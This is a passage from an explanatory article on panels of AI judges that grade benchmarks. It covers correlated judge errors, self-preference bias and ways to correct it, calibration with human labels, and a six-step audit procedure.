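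The evidence for this change in behaviour is suggestive, but the fall of 0.240 points had a standard error of 0.168, so chance could explain it. The bonus fell significantly in men's finals, by 0.530 points, but hardly changed in women's finals. Panels also grew from five judges to six, but the researchers calculated that this could explain a fall of at most 20%, and they observed a fall of 66%. At about the same time, organisers introduced an automatic alert for large gaps between judges, which makes the cause of the fall harder to identify.

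An AI judge normally isn't told how the panel will combine the scores, and it has no reputation to protect. It will usually give the same scores under any rule, so trimming can work only by removing scores afterwards. This makes the rules easier to study, because researchers can apply the mean, median and trimmed mean to the same verdicts and compare the rankings.

### How many independent judges a panel contains

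Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, made the early case for using judges from different families. They combined three small models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, into a panel. On one set of factual questions, the panel agreed with human raters at a kappa of 0.763, compared with 0.627 for GPT-4. The gap between the panel's scores and human scores also varied less from candidate to candidate, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points against 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone. The panel cost about a seventh as much as GPT-4 at the time. Part of the panel's advantage came from the prompt, because telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa to 0.725.

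Different families help less if their judges make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine judges from seven families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority label from 100 human annotators served as the correct answer. The effective number of judges is

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

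where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If the errors are unrelated, φ is 0 and the effective number is *k*. If all the judges make identical errors, φ is 1 and the effective number is 1. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise the effective number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

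The panel was right on 72.0% of items, barely better than its best member at 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Removing a judge improved the panel in six of nine cases. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its errors closely matched those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, so removing it left fewer votes for the same mistakes.

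Keeping only the best judge from each family did not solve the problem and lowered the effective number to 1.93. Errors were only slightly more correlated within families than across them, and in each of the three most similar pairs, the two judges came from different families. More elaborate voting schemes, such as weighting judges by accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Difficult items make some correlation inevitable, but even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the effective number was only 2.67.

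Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges still gave only about two effective votes by this measure. They also took panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two members with less accurate but less similar ones, which raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points in every test. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the gains could be smaller on new items.

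On a panel of nine, one related judge raises the average score by a ninth of its lift, however correlated the judges' errors are. The effective number of judges therefore does not measure favouritism. Adding unrelated judges keeps diluting one judge's favouritism long after it stops improving the panel's accuracy.

### Changing the judge itself

Developers with access to a model's weights can try to remove the preference from the judge. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (*Breaking the Mirror*, 2025) tried this by steering, or adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations while it runs. They built one such vector by subtracting the average activations behind biased verdicts from the average behind unbiased ones. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, which compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. Three other models decided which summary was better.

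The table shows how often each method changed the judge's verdict. A good method would change many verdicts in the first column and few in the others.

| Method | Wrongly chose its own summary | Rightly chose its own summary | Rightly chose the rival's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, averaged vector | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Steering, optimised vector | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Retraining on examples | 49% | 11% | 8% |

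Steering with the averaged vector mostly made the judge vote against its own work. If 40 of the judge's 100 votes for itself were wrong, steering would correct about 39 of them but wrongly reverse about 52 of the 60 correct ones. Retraining would correct about 20 and wrongly reverse about 7. Retraining was much more selective, possibly because the training examples covered all three cases. A reminder about self-preference in the prompt corrected none of the biased verdicts.

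Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling*, retrained judges without human labels. Several models answered the same request, and the researchers scored each response by how closely its meaning matched the other models' responses. They then trained every model to prefer the most typical response to the least typical. They tested this with a group of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B on three sets of factual questions. Qwen chose its own wrong answer over a correct rival 63–70% of the time before the training and 49–52% after it. Gemma's rate fell by 3 to 6 points.

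When Liu and colleagues instead grouped Qwen 2.5 7B with two of its siblings, the rate fell further, to between 30% and 41%. The method therefore doesn't require models from different families. But the rate for the largest sibling, the 14B model, rose from 21% to 31% on one dataset. This measure also mixes favouritism with a general failure to spot wrong answers, so the improvement may be partly due to better judging.

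A third method adjusts the judge's verdicts without changing the judge. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with Elo ratings, in which a win over a strong opponent raises a candidate's rating more than a win over a weak one. A small neural network then changed how much each comparison counted, partly according to how closely each answer resembled the judge's own answer to the same prompt. They trained the network to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all ten judges.

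On 100 new prompts, recalibration reduced disagreement between the judges by 63% and raised their average correlation with human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81. But the plain average of the ten judges' original ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.89. The average is therefore the better choice for anyone who can run all ten judges, and recalibration is more useful for making a single judge behave more like a panel.

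A second model can also check the judge's reasoning before the verdict becomes final. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, tested this on other biases, such as deference to experts, but not on self-preference. The best checker depended on the bias. GPT-4o was best at correcting Qwen 2.5 72B for deference to experts, but it slightly lowered accuracy when the prompt stated the user's opinion. Kimi K2.5 resisted several biases well on its own but was poor at correcting them in Qwen. A developer would therefore have to test a checker on favouritism before relying on it.

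### When most judges share the bias

Averaging, trimming, polling and recalibration all treat the panel's consensus as the standard. As with the gold judges, this reduces biases that differ between judges but not biases that all the judges share. Favouritism towards one family usually differs between judges, because most of the panel is unrelated to that family. But if every judge adds half a point to long answers, the scores are the same as if long answers were half a point better, so the two cases can't be distinguished from the judges' scores alone.

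Recalibrating judges towards their consensus can even make a panel worse. Suppose two answers both deserve a 7, but four of five judges give the longer one 7.5 and the fifth gives it 7. The panel's mean for that answer is 7.4 and the median is 7.5. The fifth judge is the only fair one, but it is furthest from the consensus, so recalibration would pull it towards the others' mistake.

Zhang and colleagues saw something similar when they removed the comparison with the judge's own answer from their network's input. The judges then agreed with one another slightly more than under the full method, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51, below where it had started. The researchers call this a "false consensus". Agreement between judges is therefore a poor measure of whether a correction has worked. In Kohli's main test, even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time.

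### What a few human labels add

Human labels can show how far the whole panel has drifted. A simple correction is

corrected mean = judge's mean on all answers + mean of (human score − judge's score) on the labelled answers

If a judge averages 7.6 over 1,000 answers, and people score a random 100 of them 0.4 points lower on average than the judge did, the corrected mean is 7.2. Random mistakes by the human raters bias the regressions on noisy human scores, but they only make this correction less precise. Any preference that the raters share would still bias it.

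Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested this kind of calibration on student essays. Twelve AI judges correlated similarly with human scores, but the strictest and most lenient differed by 219 points on a scale of 1,000. Calibrating on 30 to 100 human-scored essays was enough to remove most of the correctable error. In the worst case, the share of false fails at a pass mark fell from 56% to 10%. Judges still disagreed about particular essays, because the calibration corrected only how strict or lenient each judge was overall.

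A small set of labels is much less useful for measuring favouritism. Suppose the gap between a judge's score and a person's score has a standard deviation of 1 point. With 50 labelled answers from the judge's relatives and 50 from unrelated models, the standard error of the lift is √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2 points, so only a lift of about 0.4 points or more would be distinguishable from chance. Kohli also cites a proof that no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it grades.

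The labelled answers should be a random sample within each family. If people label only the answers on which the judges disagree, the labels will miss the mistakes that all the judges share.

### A procedure for an audit

These steps combine the remedies for a benchmark that several AI judges grade.

1. **Record the relations.** Before collecting any verdicts, list whether each judge and candidate are the same model or share a lineage, family, provider or main language, and mark what is unknown. Record the exact version of each judge. Sunkavalli found that moving to a new version shifted scores by up to 133 points out of 1,000, and that rescoring the same 20 essays detected four of five such shifts.
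2. **Cross the design.** Have every judge grade every candidate on the same prompts. Include at least three families, and preferably some candidates with no related judge and a judge with no related candidates. If this costs too much, cross a random sample of prompts and rotate the judges on the rest.
3. **Swap the orders.** Remove model names and show each pair of answers in both orders. Decide in advance how to treat reversed verdicts and how many reversals disqualify a judge.
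4. **Estimate the lift.** Remove each judge's leniency, then estimate self-preference and same-family preference separately for each judge, with confidence intervals. Use a random set of human labels to look for errors that the whole panel shares.
5. **Correct the scores.** Choose the rule before seeing the final ranking. Leaving out related scores and fitting the rest jointly is the safest default. Subtract a lift only if it comes from similar tasks, and carry its uncertainty into the result.
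6. **Report several panels.** Publish the ranking from the full panel, without related judges, with one vote per family, with the median, and from the neutral judge if there is one. Repeating the result with another provider's judge is one version of this check. If two candidates change places from one panel to another, report them as tied.
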